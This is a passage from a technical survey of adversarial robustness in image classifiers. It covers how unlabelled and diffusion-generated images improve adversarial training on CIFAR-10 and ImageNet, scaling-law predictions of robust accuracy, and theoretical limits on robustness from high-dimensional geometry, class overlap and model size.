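With more unlabelled examples, the noise averages out and leaves cθ, which points in the same direction as θ. The length of cθ doesn't matter, because the label depends only on the sign of w·x. The guesses therefore only have to be right more often than wrong. In the proof, c is at least 1/6, which means that at least 58% of the guesses are correct.

In the earlier worked case with 100 million coordinates, averaging needed about 740 labelled examples to reduce the robust error to 1%. A classifier trained on one labelled example is right 99.7% of the time. If it labels the unlabelled examples, about 750 of them are enough to reach the same robust error. In this model, the extra examples that robustness requires can therefore all be unlabelled.

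The method needs more unlabelled data when some of the images are irrelevant. Carmon and colleagues also analyse a mixture in which only a fraction α of the unlabelled inputs contain any signal. The number of relevant examples needed then grows by a factor of 1/α, so the total grows by a factor of 1/α². If half the collection is irrelevant, it has to be four times as large as one containing only relevant images.

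For CIFAR-10, robust self-training used 500,000 extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection from which CIFAR-10's creators had chosen and labelled their images. An image classifier selected the extra images for their resemblance to the ten classes. Training with them gave a robust accuracy of 62.5% at ε = 8/255 under the strongest attack tried, compared with 55.4% for TRADES on the original images. Standard accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. AutoAttack later lowered the robust accuracies to 59.5% and 53.1%, but most of the difference remained.

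In the same experiment, the extra images improved robustness only when combined with adversarial training. When Carmon and colleagues used ordinary training in the last step as well, with the same 500,000 extra images, standard accuracy reached 96.4% but robust accuracy was 0%.

To measure the effect of missing labels, they used SVHN, which has 73,000 main training images and 531,000 extra ones, all labelled. Adding the extra images without their labels raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, depending on the test. Including the true labels added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), written independently at about the same time, reports a similar result on CIFAR-10. When only 4,000 images were labelled, adding unlabelled ones raised robust accuracy by 21.7 points, more than 95% of the gain from adding the same number of labelled images.

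Extra data also helps larger networks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) lists two versions of one large network from a 2020 paper. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack is 57.1% for the version trained without extra data and 65.9% for the version trained with it.

### Images from a generative model

Suitable real images are limited, so researchers began to generate synthetic ones. Most now use a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images. Once trained, it can turn pure noise into a new image by removing the noise in steps. It can do this for a chosen class, so every synthetic image comes with a label.

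*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compiles CIFAR-10 results for different numbers of synthetic images. WRN stands for wide residual network, a type of convolutional network, and is followed by the network's depth and width multiplier. ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer with patches of 2 × 2 pixels. An epoch counts as 50,000 training images regardless of dataset size, so 2,000 epochs means 100 million images, some of them repeated.

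| Synthetic images | Network | Epochs | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-34-10 | 200 | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 400 | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 800 | 91.4% | 64.0% |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 2,400 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 50 million | WRN-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
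| 50 million, with an added training signal | ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 95.1% | 72.0% |

The rows differ in training length and network as well as in the number of images. The first step, from none to 1 million images, also doubles the training length and uses a slightly shallower network. The step from 1 million to 20 million keeps the same network but triples the training length. The step to 50 million uses a much larger network or one of a different type. However, doubling the training length with 1 million images added only 0.6 points, so longer training by itself probably explains little of the early gain.

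*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner comparison. Wu and colleagues trained the same transformer for 1,000 epochs each time and varied only the share of synthetic images, which they drew from a stock of 50 million. Robust accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack was 56.9% with only real images, rose to 62.6% with 10% synthetic images and 71.3% with 50%, and peaked at 73.8% with 90%. With only synthetic images, it was 73.6%. The result for real images alone is probably too low, because Wu and colleagues never stopped training early and that run would have suffered most from robust overfitting.

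### How the same 50,000 images can go further

The diffusion models in these experiments were trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so their output can't contain any information about horses or trucks beyond what was in those images or built into the model's design. Yet adding the synthetic images raises robust accuracy by more than ten points.

The Gaussian model makes this even more surprising. Suppose a learner averages its examples to estimate θ, generates a million new examples around that estimate, and averages those. The result is almost exactly the original estimate, including its errors. No other method could beat Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound either, because it applies to every algorithm, including those that train a generator.

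Synthetic images could not have helped if adversarial training had already been making the best possible use of the 50,000 images. Much of the low robust accuracy of earlier networks therefore came from a training method that did not use all the information in the data, rather than from a shortage of data. Hanneke and Shaeiri's theory of voting classifiers had also raised this possibility.

It is less clear what the generator contributes. Its huge supply of images may simply prevent memorisation, and Wu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They kept the final network from each run, and with 50 million synthetic images, longer training still improved robustness, whereas in robust overfitting it reduces robustness. Repeating the real images did no visible harm, even though at their usual mixture of one real image to four synthetic ones, the longest run would have shown the network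 each real image about 2,000 times.

Preventing memorisation can't fully explain why synthetic images help, though, because early stopping also limits memorisation but is less effective. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped WRN-34-20 has an AutoAttack accuracy of 53.4%, ten percentage points below the smaller WRN-28-10 trained with 1 million synthetic images. Early stopping limits memorisation by ending training, whereas a network trained with synthetic images can keep learning, and what it learns must be useful for real images.

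That depends on how realistic the synthetic images are. Researchers usually measure image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of synthetic and real images and is zero for a perfect match. Bartoldson and colleagues varied quality by having the same diffusion model remove noise in 5, 6, 7, 10 or 20 steps. The FID fell from 35.5 with five steps to 1.8 with 20. For a given amount of computation, better images gave a lower loss under attack. Results on RobustBench also suggest that better images help. The WRN-70-16 reached 66.1% with 100 million images from an earlier diffusion model and 70.7% with half as many from a better one, although other details of training had also changed.

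Huang and colleagues doubt that quality is the main reason. They cite earlier work that found diffusion images easier to classify than real ones. In their analysis, a network trained with synthetic images needed 11 directions in its last layer to keep 99% of its standard accuracy, compared with 14 for a network trained on real images alone. A generator may mostly produce typical members of each class and leave out the odd and mislabelled ones, which would make the network's task simpler. Realism could still help, since an image can be both realistic and typical. Comparing sets of synthetic images with the same FID but different difficulty could separate the two effects.

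A third answer is that learning to generate images extracts information from them that learning to classify them doesn't. Huang and colleagues test this idea with the added training signal in the table. While the classifier trains on an attacked image, they feed the original image, with a little noise added, to the diffusion model and record its internal activity. They then use a small auxiliary network to match the classifier's internal activity to the diffusion model's, and penalize the classifier when the match is poor.

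Even without synthetic images, this raised AutoAttack accuracy on the WRN-34-10 from 55.3% to 57.7% and standard accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2%. In a control experiment with 1 million synthetic images, the researchers replaced the diffusion model with a classifier of the same design trained on the same noisy images. Robust accuracy fell to 62.6%, below the 63.4% reached without any added signal, so something about learning to generate images evidently helps. But the signal alone adds only 2.4 points of robust accuracy, far less than synthetic images do, and it usually adds about one point or less when combined with them.

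Earlier experiments on superposition, the overlapping storage of features, hadn't varied the amount of data. Huang and colleagues did, by adding synthetic images to the adversarial training of their ImageNet classifiers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the classifiers and found that the added images made the networks' activity easier to reconstruct from a few features. This could mean less superposition or just fewer features, as with Gorton and Lewis's similar measurements.

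### A formula for robust accuracy

If synthetic images are practically unlimited, one can ask how far they could take adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues addressed this with scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. They trained eight wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, showing each image only about once. They then fitted the formula

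L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′,

where L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E′ is what remains when both are infinite. Image quality enters through the last two terms, and with the fitted constants the formula becomes

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89(1 + FID)^−0.28/D^0.23 + 0.48(1 + FID)^0.16.

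A second fit converts the loss into robust accuracy:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L.

These accuracies refer to a 40-step PGD attack and tend to be about one point higher than under AutoAttack.

The fits showed that the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the number of images it had trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images, reached 71.6% with the same amount of computation, compared with 70.7% for the previous record-holder. Another network, trained only on 300 million synthetic images, reached 71.7%. The largest network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, with one real image for every seven synthetic ones. It reached 73.7% under AutoAttack, then a record.

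The formula gives 73.6% for a network and dataset of that size, if one ignores the real images and uses the best generator's FID of 1.65. It can also estimate the effect of changing each input in turn.

| Network and data | Predicted loss | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 366 million parameters, 500 million images | 0.695 | 73.6% |
| The same network, ten times as many images | 0.664 | 76.0% |
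| The same network, unlimited images | 0.620 | 79.3% |
| Unlimited network and images | 0.561 | 83.7% |
| Unlimited network and perfect images (FID = 0) | 0.480 | 89.8% |

More data of the same kind would therefore add fewer than six points. The predicted ceiling near 90% applies only if the synthetic images are also indistinguishable from real ones by FID. With the seven-step images, whose FID is 6.8, the ceiling would be about 76%.

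Getting close to 90% would also be impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with perfect images. That is several hundred million times as many as their largest run used, and would take 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024 about 3,000 years. They conclude that better training methods and network designs are needed, not just more computation.

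The ceiling is much less certain than the slow pace of improvement, because it depends on the choice of formula and on extrapolation over many orders of magnitude. The term E′ builds a floor into the loss before any fitting. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simpler curve, without a floor, to networks trained on images with an FID of 1.76. At 10²⁵ operations, this curve predicts a loss of 0.50, below the minimum of 0.56 that the formula above gives for such images at any scale. For the same amount of computation, the simpler curve predicts an accuracy of about 88%, and the formula above predicts about 80%. A third formula, which accounts for overfitting to poor images, has a floor but puts the accuracy ceiling for perfect images at about 87%.

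### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

A ceiling below 100% might mean that the training method has limits, or that some test images are impossible to classify correctly. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified before or after an attack. Three people gave each attacked image one of the ten labels and rated their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, served as a fourth rater. The three people later labelled the original images as well.

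The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the correct label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid, which is 7.3% of the whole test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the network, for example seeing a dog where the original showed a horse. In the rest, they could not make out a clear object.

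On average, the people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. Assuming they would have labelled all the other attacked test images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, close to the formula's ceiling for perfect images. The estimate that a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their labels comes from this figure. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the best network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

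All three raters belonged to the research team, which is a serious weakness because they knew the purpose of the study and may have had expectations about the answer. Three raters are also too few to show how much people differ. Some of their errors had nothing to do with the attack, since they mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of these CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels wide. The match between human accuracy and the predicted ceiling could easily be a coincidence, because the ceiling varies so much from one formula to another.

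The count could also be too low. The raters saw only images that AutoAttack had made for one network and that fooled it. Some of the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly might also have an ambiguous version within the budget, but AutoAttack doesn't search for ambiguity. The number of invalid images probably also depends on the network under attack, because earlier work found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones.

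Invalid images can affect training too. Bartoldson and colleagues show a training-style attack that makes a horse look like something between a horse and a dog while the label stays "horse", a finding they call preliminary. If this happens often, the model is partly learning from wrong labels during adversarial training, and adding more images won't correct that.

### The best results so far

As of late 2026, the highest AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 appears to be 74.97%, which Wu and colleagues reached with a vision transformer whose standard accuracy was 95.76%. They used the same 50 million synthetic images throughout, so their gains came from the network and the length of training.

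| Network | Epochs | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 71.3% |
| ViT-L/2 (larger) | 2,000 | 72.2% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 72.5% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 75.0% |

This result shows that the type of network can matter as much as a large increase in data. It doesn't contradict Bartoldson and colleagues' curves, which describe only wide residual networks.

RobustBench's May 2026 list doesn't include Wu and colleagues' network, and Bartoldson and colleagues' is still first at 73.71%. Entries also have to withstand any stronger attacks that other researchers propose. The accuracy of one CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench fell from 44.78% under AutoAttack to 42.25% under an attack designed for that network. The top CIFAR-100 entry has an accuracy of 42.66%, and Wu and colleagues report 44.07% under AutoAttack.

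For ImageNet, the usual budget is 4/255, half that for CIFAR-10. The top entry on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 59.68% and a standard accuracy of 78.62%, while an ordinarily trained network has a robust accuracy of 0%. The list contains only some of the published models, so higher results may exist. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) notes that advances on ImageNet had come from larger networks, whereas CIFAR-10 had benefited from extra images. It adds that attacking every image during training makes it hard to scale up further. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that replacing a network's first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a few convolutional layers made a significant difference to robustness.

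Synthetic images also help on ImageNet. When Huang and colleagues added 4 million synthetic images to the training data of ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 49.4% to 54.3%. Their added training signal brought it to 56.4%. For a vision transformer, the synthetic images raised accuracy from 51.6% to 54.9%.

All these networks started from DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2 that was also trained without adversarial examples. A transformer trained from scratch with the same synthetic images reached only 48.1%. Starting from DINOv3 added almost seven points, about twice the gain from the 4 million synthetic images, even though DINOv2's accuracy had collapsed under PGD.

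## Vulnerability that unlimited data would not remove

Adversarial training on millions of synthetic images still leaves a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images misclassified. Theorists have asked what could still fail if a learner knew the distribution D exactly. In high dimensions, every input could lie close to an error, the classes could overlap, or the most accurate rule could itself be fragile. The learner could also use the wrong rule, too small a model or too little computing power. Theorems support each of these possibilities, so the main issue is whether photographs meet the theorems' assumptions.

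### Errors close to almost every point

Suppose the inputs are random points on the surface of a ball, and a classifier is wrong only inside a round cap that covers 1% of the surface. On a three-dimensional ball, the cap extends 11 degrees from its centre, and a random point is on average 79 degrees from its edge. In 500 dimensions, a cap covering the same 1% extends 84 degrees from its centre, almost to the equator, and a random point is on average only 6 degrees from the nearest error.

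This happens because the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1/√n, or 0.045 when n = 500. Almost every point therefore lies close to the equator, whichever direction one calls north. Only 1% of points have a northern coordinate above 0.104, which is 2.33 standard deviations. A typical point has to move only about 0.104 to enter the cap, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. Daniely's proof for random networks uses this effect, which is called concentration of measure.

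An isoperimetric inequality (a theorem about which shapes have the smallest boundary for their size) shows that a cap is the best case for the classifier: for a given error rate, it gives the greatest average distance from a point to the nearest error. That average distance is at most about z/√n, where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal draw exceeds with probability equal to the error rate.

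| Error rate | 500 dimensions | 3,072 dimensions | 150,528 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.104 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.010 |
| 1 in a million | 0.213 | 0.086 | 0.012 |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved this bound and tested it on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The task is to tell which sphere a point comes from. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They attacked it with a form of PGD that keeps the point on its own sphere, so the right answer can't change. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18.

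However, the theorem covers only classifiers that make some errors, and in this task enough data can remove all errors. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. It classifies every point correctly if all 500 of the ellipsoid's half-axes are between 1 and 1.3 long. After training on 50 million points, all the half-axes were within this range and the network had no adversarial examples. After training on only 1 million, more than 300 were outside it, although the estimated error rate was far below one in a billion. The training objective also mattered. When the researchers started the network at a perfect solution, 1,000 training steps lowered its average loss but introduced adversarial examples.

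Photographs don't fit the sphere model well, because they vary much more in some directions than others. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an imaginary error region that covers 1% of MNIST and lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Geometry would therefore allow a network with about the same accuracy to be five times as robust. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restates the sphere theorem and concludes that it probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

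### Bounds that cover perfect classifiers

Other theorems don't require the classifier to make any errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider images as points in a cube with one dimension for each pixel value, scaled from 0 to 1. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, where U = 1 means that the class is spread evenly over all of it. If a classifier assigns at most half the cube to that class, then the share of the class that it misclassifies, or that lies within an ℓ2 distance ε of a different label, is at least

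1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

(This is the version in Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, which corrects a misprint in the original.)

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the vulnerable share is over 99%, whatever the number of dimensions. In a cube with 3,072 dimensions, two random points are about 23 apart, so a distance of 1 is small. The result depends heavily on the norm. If ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, a sharper version of the theorem guarantees that at least 94% of some class is vulnerable at the customary ℓ2 budget of 0.5. At the customary ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it guarantees only 13%.

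If the classifier is perfect, the nearby point with a different label belongs to another class. It is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, because the correct label has changed. For such a classifier, the theorem shows that the perturbation budget is too large for these classes, which touch each other and fill the whole cube.

Photographs of one class fill almost none of the cube, so U is enormous. If each of the 3,072 values in a class varied over only half its range, U would be at least 2 to the power 3,072. The theorem would then guarantee nothing for ε below about 26, which is more than the distance between two random points. Shafahi and colleagues argue that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions. They enlarged MNIST images by replacing every pixel with a square block of identical pixels. This adds dimensions but multiplies all ℓ2 distances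 by the same factor, so the limit on robustness stays the same relative to the size of the image. Ordinarily trained networks still became easier to fool on the enlarged images, so this added vulnerability must come from the training.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replace the cube with a generative model. It draws d independent normal numbers and converts them smoothly into an image, so that a change of length 1 in those numbers changes the image by at most L. If no class covers more than half of the images, any classifier gives a different label within a distance η for a share of at least

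1 − 1.25 · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L, this is 83%. If L = 1 and the images are scaled to a typical length of √d, the required change is 20% of an image's length when d = 100 and 2% when d = 10,000.

Fawzi and colleagues calculated the bound for a generator with d = 100 trained on CIFAR-10. For any classifier, a perturbation of at most 10% of the typical image length can change the answer on at least a quarter of the images. The corresponding figure was 0.02% for an ordinary wide residual network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one, so the networks were about 500 and 50 times more fragile than the theorem requires.

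The same argument may explain why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. The proof shows that if two classifiers disagree on only a small share of images, a single perturbation can usually fool both, however they were trained. But it guarantees this only for perturbations as large as those in the bound, and real attacks transfer with much smaller ones.

The theorems don't depend on how a classifier works, so they apply to human vision too. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if small changes can't fool people, then natural images can't come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional. People misjudge some attacked images, but ordinary networks misjudge nearly all of them. An explanation that applies equally to people and networks can't account for that difference.

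### Experiments with larger images

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real images come closer to meeting the theorists' assumptions as image resolution increases. They used photographs of seeds and food, and AI-generated pictures labelled by the program that made them. To measure how much of the cube each class occupies, they fitted a box around its images and wrote the box's volume as exp(−λn), where n is the number of pixel values. For a class with a limited density, λ would shrink towards zero as n grew. Instead, the average λ for the seed photographs rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96.

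With λ = 0.80, Shafahi and colleagues' bound gives no information until the average squared change per pixel value exceeds about 0.25, which is equivalent to changing every value by half its full range. Real attacks typically needed an average squared change between 0.000001 and 0.0001. The boxes are probably too small, because the researchers had to make most of their images by cropping, rotating and otherwise altering far fewer originals. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for the bound to be useful.

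Higher resolution made networks easier to fool. The researchers trained 192 networks, covering four designs, four resolutions and four kinds of training or defence for each dataset. They measured the average squared change per pixel value needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, this figure for the most robust network fell about 6-fold on food images and 23-fold on the AI-generated pictures.

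The number of pixel values rises 39-fold over the same range. If the extra pixels only repeated existing ones, as in the enlarged MNIST images, the limit on the average squared change would stay the same. If the images filled the cube evenly, the total distance to another label would stay about the same, and the average squared change would fall 39-fold. The observed figures lie between these two cases. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry or the design of the networks. Using smaller images isn't an easy remedy, because reducing the number of features also leaves less information for telling the classes apart, as Xiong and colleagues point out.

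### Classes that overlap

If two images are at most 2ε apart, an attacker who can change each one by up to ε can move both to their midpoint. If one shows a cat and the other a horse, any classifier will then misclassify at least one of them.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turn this observation into an exact limit for two equally common classes. Suppose 2,000 cat images and 2,000 horse images include 500 such pairs, with no image in more than one pair. Every classifier then fails on at least 500 of the 4,000 images, a robust error of 12.5%. If 500 is the largest possible number of pairs, some classifier achieves exactly that error.

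For general distributions, the tool is optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Moving an image of one class onto an image of the other costs 0 if the attacker can merge the two and 1 otherwise. If C is the lowest possible average cost, then

lowest possible robust error = (1 − C)/2.

In the example, moving a quarter of the images adds nothing to C, so C is 0.75. The same method gives the exact lowest possible error for the Gaussian clouds of Schmidt and colleagues, for any number of training examples. The original proof gave only a lower bound.

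Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the minimum error any classifier could achieve under attack for two classes from each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 2,000 training images per class. For the CIFAR-10 pair, cats and horses, the minimum was zero for every ℓ∞ budget up to 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. Overlap between these images therefore can't explain the errors of existing networks at 8/255. With ℓ2 attacks on the same pair, adversarial training stopped working at a budget of about 1.5, although much larger budgets were needed to force every classifier's error to 50%. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends this approach to many classes and to losses such as cross-entropy.

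Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest images with different labels in four complete datasets. One of these, Restricted ImageNet, contains only some of ImageNet's classes.

| Dataset | Twice the budget they used | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
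| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

A handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels were first excluded from the last two datasets. The MNIST images are far enough apart even for the customary perturbation budget of 0.3.

They then prove that if all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that withstands any change smaller than r. This classifier gives each input the label of the closest class. After a change smaller than r, an image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so its label stays the same.

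This classifier would need unlimited data, because it compares an input with every possible image of each class. With a finite training set, a new photograph may be far from all the training images of its own class. The gaps in the table could also shrink with more images, since a larger collection is more likely to contain a truck that looks almost like a car. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that near-identical images from different classes must be rare, because they hardly occur in the test sets.

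The separation of the classes also affects what the predicted ceiling near 90% on CIFAR-10 means. Even if an attacked picture of a horse looks like a dog to people, a classifier could in principle still recover the label "horse", because the attack could not have produced that picture from any original picture of a dog. To score above the human level, a classifier would then have to disagree with people about what some pictures show.

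Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the gap between theory and practice. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 50 points less accurate on attacked test images than on attacked training images. With the TRADES training method, adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, narrowed this difference from 43 to 26 points and raised test accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 48.6% to 52.3%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also finds that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. If that is right, the remaining errors on these datasets come from what networks learn from finite data rather than from overlap between the classes.

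### When the most accurate rule is fragile

A robust classifier may exist but be less accurate on unaltered inputs than a fragile one. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that this can happen in a simple model. The version in *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) has two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. The first feature of an input equals its label 90% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the d other features is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 10/√d times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

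If d is 10,000, each weak feature averages 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its mean is ten standard deviations from zero. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is practically never wrong on unaltered inputs. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can shift the mean from 0.1 to −0.1 and make this classifier wrong on practically every input. The same attacker can reduce the first feature only from 1 to 0.8, which leaves its sign unchanged, so a classifier that uses that sign alone is right 90% of the time with or without an attack.

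No classifier can combine the advantages of both. After the attack, the weak features of a +1 input look exactly like those of an unaltered −1 input. The first feature is still positive in 90% of the attacked +1 inputs, while it is positive in only 10% of unaltered −1 inputs. When the first feature is positive, a classifier can't tell these two kinds of input apart, even though they need opposite labels. If it labels the attacked inputs correctly, it mislabels the unaltered ones, which are one-ninth as common. A classifier's robust accuracy can therefore be at most nine times its error rate on unaltered inputs.

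| Standard accuracy | Upper limit on robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 45% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 0.9% |

As in the earlier example with two numbers, more data would not make an ordinary learner robust. Bhagoji and colleagues found a milder version of this conflict in Gaussian data. An ℓ∞ attacker can erase any feature whose average is smaller than the budget, so the best classifier for one budget ignores features that are useful at a smaller budget.

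Yang and colleagues reply that the two classes in this model overlap, because a draw from a normal distribution can take any value and the first feature is sometimes wrong. Their measurements suggest that photographs of different classes don't overlap in this way. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) also distinguishes problems where the conflict persists with infinite data from those where it comes from having too few examples.

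Progress on CIFAR-10 suggests that much of the conflict there between robustness and standard accuracy came from limited data and imperfect training. As adversarially trained networks became more robust, their standard accuracy also rose, and the best now come close to ordinarily trained networks. Any remaining conflict therefore reduces standard accuracy only slightly, at least at the level of robustness reached so far.

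### Nearest neighbours with unlimited examples

Some learning rules stay vulnerable as data grows, even though a better rule would become robust. Yizhen Wang, Somesh Jha and Kamalika Chaudhuri showed this for nearest-neighbour classifiers in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2018). Whether such a classifier becomes robust depends on k, the number of neighbours that vote on the label.

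Suppose each training example in some region has an 80% chance of the label +1 and a 20% chance of −1, so the best answer there is always +1. With k = 1, a nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training example, so the −1 labels do the same harm as the memorised wrong labels in Sanyal and colleagues' theorem. As the number of examples grows, an attacker needs a smaller change to the input to reach a −1 example.

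Using five neighbours only delays this. The chance that at least three of five labels are −1 is 5.8%, so groups with a wrong majority are less common than single wrong labels. But as examples accumulate, the attacker can reach more and more different groups, and eventually one of them has a wrong majority. The same happens for any fixed k.

If k grows quickly enough with the size of the training set, the chance that a group has a wrong majority falls faster than the number of groups rises. With 101 neighbours, that chance is below one in a billion. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that when k grows this quickly, the classifier's robustness approaches that of the Bayes-optimal classifier.

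Matching the Bayes-optimal classifier doesn't always make a classifier robust. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, the Bayes-optimal classifier is fragile, so a nearest-neighbour rule with a growing k would become fragile too as it approached that classifier. Yang and colleagues describe another remedy, adversarial pruning, which deletes training examples until any two from different classes are at least 2r apart. Under certain conditions, some classifiers trained on the remaining examples approach the highest possible robust accuracy as the amount of data grows.

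If labels are never wrong and classes are well separated, even a classifier that copies the label of the single nearest training example becomes robust with enough data. Photographs nearly meet both conditions, apart from a few wrong labels. But the photographs in existing collections are too far apart for results about unlimited data to apply.

### Models that are too small for their data

A model with a fixed number of parameters may also be unable to fit more data smoothly. A model is smooth if its output never changes quickly as the input moves, which makes it harder to fool. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke prove that fitting n noisy examples with d dimensions smoothly takes roughly n × d parameters, while about n are enough if the fit need not be smooth.

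The proof uses concentration of measure again. Suppose the inputs have a length of about 1 and spread over d dimensions like points on a sphere. Almost all of them then lie close to any large region, so a function with maximum slope L takes nearly the same value everywhere, with a typical variation of only L/√d. To fit random noise in the labels, the function has to be higher at some training inputs and lower at others, in a pattern unrelated to where they lie. The probability that one particular function does this by chance is about exp(−nd/L²), leaving out constants. A model with p parameters offers roughly exp(p) distinct functions to choose from. It can therefore expect to include a suitable one only if p is at least nd/L², which gives

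L ≥ √(nd/p).

With p fixed, quadrupling the number of examples doubles the lower bound on the model's steepest slope. More data can therefore make smoothness harder to achieve if the model keeps fitting the noise. The law does not apply to a model that stops fitting noise or whose training labels contain none. It also constrains only the steepest slope anywhere, so a model can satisfy it and still be smooth around most inputs.

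For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images and 3,072 values per image, n × d is about 154 million, similar to the number of parameters in the networks that do best under attack. But photographs don't spread evenly over all 3,072 dimensions. If d were closer to 20, as Salvatore and colleagues' measurements of natural images suggest, about a million parameters would be enough.

The experiments with synthetic images also show how much the condition about noise matters. With 50 million images, n × d is about 150 billion, more than 500 times the number of parameters in the WRN-70-16 that reached 70.7% robust accuracy. The extra images did not harm that network. It was trained on each one only about twice, and synthetic images probably contain few wrong labels to memorise. The law is more relevant to smaller datasets on which a network trains until it has fitted every label.

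### Robust rules that are too hard to find

A learner could have enough data and a large enough model but still lack the computing power to find a robust classifier. In *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (2018), Sébastien Bubeck, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn prove that for many tasks, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to find one. But the method may take exponentially long, because it can require checking a huge number of candidates.

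They then construct a two-class task that an ordinary linear classifier learns easily. A classifier that withstands large perturbations exists for this task, but no efficient algorithm in a broad family can find one that withstands even small perturbations.

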